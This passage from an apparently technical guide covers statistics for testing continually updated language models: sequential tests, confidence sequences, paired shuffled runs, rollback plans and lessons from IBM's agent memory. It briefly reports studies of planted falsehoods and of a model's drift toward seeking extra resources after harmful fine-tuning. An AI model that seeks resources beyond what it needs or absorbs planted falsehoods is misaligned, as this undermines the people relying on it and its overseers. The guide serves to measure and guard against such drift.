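
(variance between runs) / (number of runs) + (variance between probes) / (number of probes)

and extra probes reduce only the second term.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, measured how much task order matters for models that predict vehicle paths. They trained four methods on four kinds of road in all 24 orders, three times each. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two measures, the error on the newest task and the change in performance on earlier ones. An evaluator who repeated a single order would have missed all of it. But at least 90% of the effect of order came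 from which task was first, because the models could not learn the smallest task from scratch. A released language model doesn't start from scratch, so order may matter less for it.

Each shuffled version of the stream has its own control run, and the evaluator should treat the two runs as one observation. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) does this for medical language tasks, with eight orders. If three shuffled versions of the example stream give planting losses of 40, 45 and 32 points, the average is 39, but with only three pairs the 95% interval runs from 23 to 55. Eight pairs with the same average and spread would narrow it to between 33.5 and 44.5.

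More checkpoints from one run can't replace these repeats. Wang points out that when every checkpoint is scored on the same questions, the curve shows how much the model's answers vary but not how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen, because that choice affects every point. A smooth decline can therefore look more certain than it is.

The evaluator should also compare repeated tests of the same model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested 40 versions and settings of two models twice each for changes in behavior such as seeking extra resources. For resource seeking, the 95% interval for the difference between the two tests excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Readings of one unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between servers, so the planted and control copies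 should run on the same server.

A report of "no significant decline" should state how large a decline the test could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If accuracy falls by 1 point with a standard error of 1.5, that interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.5. The evaluator can rule out a loss of more than 3.5 points, but not a loss of 3.

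### Looking at every checkpoint

With a checkpoint every 20 updates, a run of 300 updates gives the evaluator 15 chances to find a decline that is significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent and the model was not declining, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

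In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated this problem with an analyst who checked the ranking of six equally accurate models 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. When the analyst checked only once, at a time fixed in advance, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

The simplest solution is to name one checkpoint in advance, usually the last, and base the conclusion on that. An evaluator who wants to test all 15 can require a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, each time. Both approaches require a fixed schedule, but other methods let the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

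### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a test of this kind in 1945 for quality control in factories. Here it is for deciding whether one checkpoint has lost too many of the facts that the model knew at release:

1. Choose an acceptable loss and an unacceptable one, such as 6% and 12%.
2. Choose the error rates. With a 5% chance of rejecting a model at the acceptable loss and a 20% chance of passing one at the unacceptable loss, the thresholds are ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.
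3. Start a total at zero and draw a probe at random. If the answer is wrong, add ln(0.12/0.06), or 0.693. If it is right, add ln(0.88/0.94), or −0.066.
4. Report an unacceptable loss if the total reaches 2.77 and an acceptable one if it falls to −1.56. Otherwise, draw another probe.

A model passes if it gets the first 24 probes right, which brings its total to −1.58. If the 30th answer is the sixth wrong one, the total is 2.58 and the test continues. If the next answer is also wrong, the total rises to 3.27 and the model fails. When the true loss is 12%, the test takes about 76 probes on average.

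Metales and Grabenheinrich used the same two thresholds in the regression test that failed to filter out lies. Their version works with the fall in each fact's belief margin, d, instead of right and wrong answers:

total = (δ/σ²) × [sum of d − n(μ₀ + δ/2)]

Here μ₀ is the normal fall (0.446), δ is the further fall (0.203), σ² is the variance of d, and n is the number of facts scored. If the average fall is 0.60 and σ is 0.5, the total is 1.07 after 25 facts, 2.13 after 50 and 3.20 after 75, at which point the test reports harm.

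The researchers do not claim that this test keeps its nominal error rates of 5% and 20%, because Wald's calculation assumes independent observations and a known variance. Their program estimates σ² from the facts scored so far, and an estimate that is too low by chance inflates the total. It also has only 200 facts, so it must sometimes decide before the total reaches either threshold. The program reuses those facts after every update, so a fact with an unusually fragile margin can trigger repeated alarms. Each new test also adds another chance of a false alarm.

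### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after each answer and stop at any time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) generalises Wald's test to build such sequences under much weaker assumptions.

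One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model's error rate is above some limit. For a limit of 6%, a wrong answer could multiply the gambler's money by 1.94 and a right one by 0.94. If exactly 6% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 1.94 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. If the gambler reaches 20, the evaluator can reject the claim that the error rate is 6% or less. The evaluator repeats this for every possible error rate, with bets in both directions, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence sequence.

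This protection requires more answers. If 12% of answers are wrong, the gambler needs about 120 answers to reach 20 units, while Wald's test needs 76 on average, partly because it can also stop by wrongly passing the model. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation, their method based on such bets produced a false statement in only 1.6% of runs.

These methods account for repeated looks but not for related probes. To handle related probes, the evaluator should draw whole groups of them in random order and use each group's average score as one observation. When a method needs an estimate of the variance, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers a version that accounts for the estimation, but its guarantee is only approximate and requires a large sample.

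### Summarising a run

Two runs can lose the same number of facts in very different ways. In this example, one loses facts steadily and the other collapses near the end:

| Measure | Steady run | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at update 100 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Loss at update 200 | 6.7% | 1% |
| Loss at update 300 | 10% | 10% |
| Slope of the best straight line, per 100 updates | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
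| Estimated time to a 5% loss | 150 updates | 244 updates |

The runs have the same final loss and nearly the same slope, so neither measure reveals the collapse. The time to a set loss does differ between the runs, and it is useful for deciding how often to rebuild a model. But it makes the late collapse look safer, even though that model lost nine points in its last 100 updates. An evaluator should therefore report the final loss, the time to a set loss and the loss in each third of the run. If a run never reaches the set loss, the evaluator should record its time as "more than 300 updates", because leaving the run out would bias the average.

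A final score also doesn't show temporary drops in accuracy. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in turn. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. But when they tested it after every training step, its lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5%. When they tested it every 1,000 steps, that average was 3.6%, because the model had often partly recovered by the next test.

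Averages over facts can hide just as much as averages over time. Suppose a model knew 1,000 facts at release:

| Group | Known at release | Still right at update 300 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 300 | 294 | 2% |
| Science | 300 | 291 | 3% |
| Sport | 200 | 190 | 5% |
| History | 150 | 144 | 4% |
| Company head offices | 50 | 6 | 88% |
| All | 1,000 | 925 | 7.5% |

The model would pass a test that allowed an overall loss of 10%, yet it is useless for finding a company's head office. The evaluator should report the loss for the worst group as well as the average.

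However, the worst group will look bad partly by chance. If a model has 20 groups of 50 facts and a true loss of 5% in each, there is a 54% chance that at least one group will show a loss of 12% or more. New probes for that group can show whether the loss is real. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's study, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice did not change the overall score across seven traits, but the model's score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for that trait and found a smaller but still clear fall of 12 points.

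### Monitoring a live system

Planting falsehoods in a product that people are using could misinform them, so the evaluator should plant them in a separate copy of the current version. This copy should learn from the same incoming articles as the product, through the same filters. Nothing it writes should reach the product, and the operator should delete the copy after the test. Repeating the test every few weeks shows whether the current version absorbs falsehoods more readily than the release version did.

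The operator also needs to know how many false claims the product itself accepts. This requires people to check a random sample of accepted articles, since complaints cover only the errors that users notice. A product that takes in 20 articles every five hours accepts about 2,900 a month. If people check 300 of these at random and find 6 false, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 20 to 125 false articles that month.

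Automatic quality signals are not a substitute for checked answers. In the long-conversation experiments in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's replies became more consistent with one another between turns 6 and 15 while its accuracy halved, so an alarm for falling consistency would not have detected the decline.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, apply the betting method to a question-answering system whose operator keeps replacing its parts. Testing each new version separately at the 5% level would raise the chance of at least one error to 99.4% after 100 independent tests. They instead run one continuous bet across all versions, set each version's error limit with newly labelled questions, and divide a fixed error budget among those limits. In simulated deployments with a total error budget of 5%, the alarm went off in all 210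 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without one.

Fixed bets can delay detection in a long deployment. With the multipliers used above, 500 answers at an error rate of 2% would leave the gambler with almost nothing, and a later rise to 12% would take about 1,100 more answers to detect. Dubey and Huo instead adjust the stake according to past results. Their method also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, so it can be used with fixed probes but usually not with ordinary user questions.

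#### Deciding in advance when to roll back

An operator who sets the limits after seeing the results may find reasons to keep a version that took a lot of work. A written plan could look like this:

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of facts known at release | The bet against a 6% limit reaches 20 units | Restore the last version that passed |
| A named group of facts | Loss above 20%, confirmed with new probes | Pause updates and restore if necessary |
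| Audit of accepted articles | The interval for false articles lies entirely above 2% | Stop learning from the sources responsible |
| Falsehoods in the test copy | Absorption is significantly higher than at release | Pause updates and check the filter and training settings |

The first signal alone would miss most targeted falsehoods, as the failed regression test did.

An operator can restore an undamaged version only if they kept one. If an audit takes two weeks to find a false article, a product that updates every five hours will have gone through 67 more versions by then. The operator could keep every checkpoint for a month, and only one per week from before that. With a log of accepted articles, they can return to the last checkpoint before the false article and repeat the later updates without it, which keeps most of the true material.

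#### IBM's experience with agent memory

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong when IBM deployed a memory system for AI agents. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons. The software merges similar lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons each guideline combines.

A guideline with a high count could still be wrong. One such guideline told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it took a first page of five items to be the last and missed the rest. It had passed this task without the guideline. After the team reworded the guideline by hand, the success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The researchers now consider a check for correctness or age the most important part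 missing from their system, and would not run such a memory unattended without one.

Other faults produced no visible error. In one test, the model's interface rejected a setting, and the software ignored the error message. Every task failed after a single call to the model, but the log looked plausible. An evaluation of IBM's CUGA assistant on 50 tasks found no significant effect from memory. The team later discovered that the memory had never grown beyond its initial contents, because one part of the program never called the function that saves memories.

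That last fault is especially dangerous in a test for error accumulation, because a model that never updates will show no decline. Before accepting a good result, evaluators should confirm that the weights or stored notes changed after each update and that the model learned some of the true new facts. Jayaram and colleagues similarly recommend checking that the number of stored memories grows, requiring a minimum number of model calls per task, and stopping with a clear error when a task fails.

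They also measured how much results vary between identical runs. With one model, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure, though the total number of successes barely changed. The team now treats differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, so the repaired CUGA memory's first result with GPT-4.1, a gain of about two tasks, was too small to count as an improvement. With another model the gain was about nine tasks, and both runs with memory beat both runs without it.
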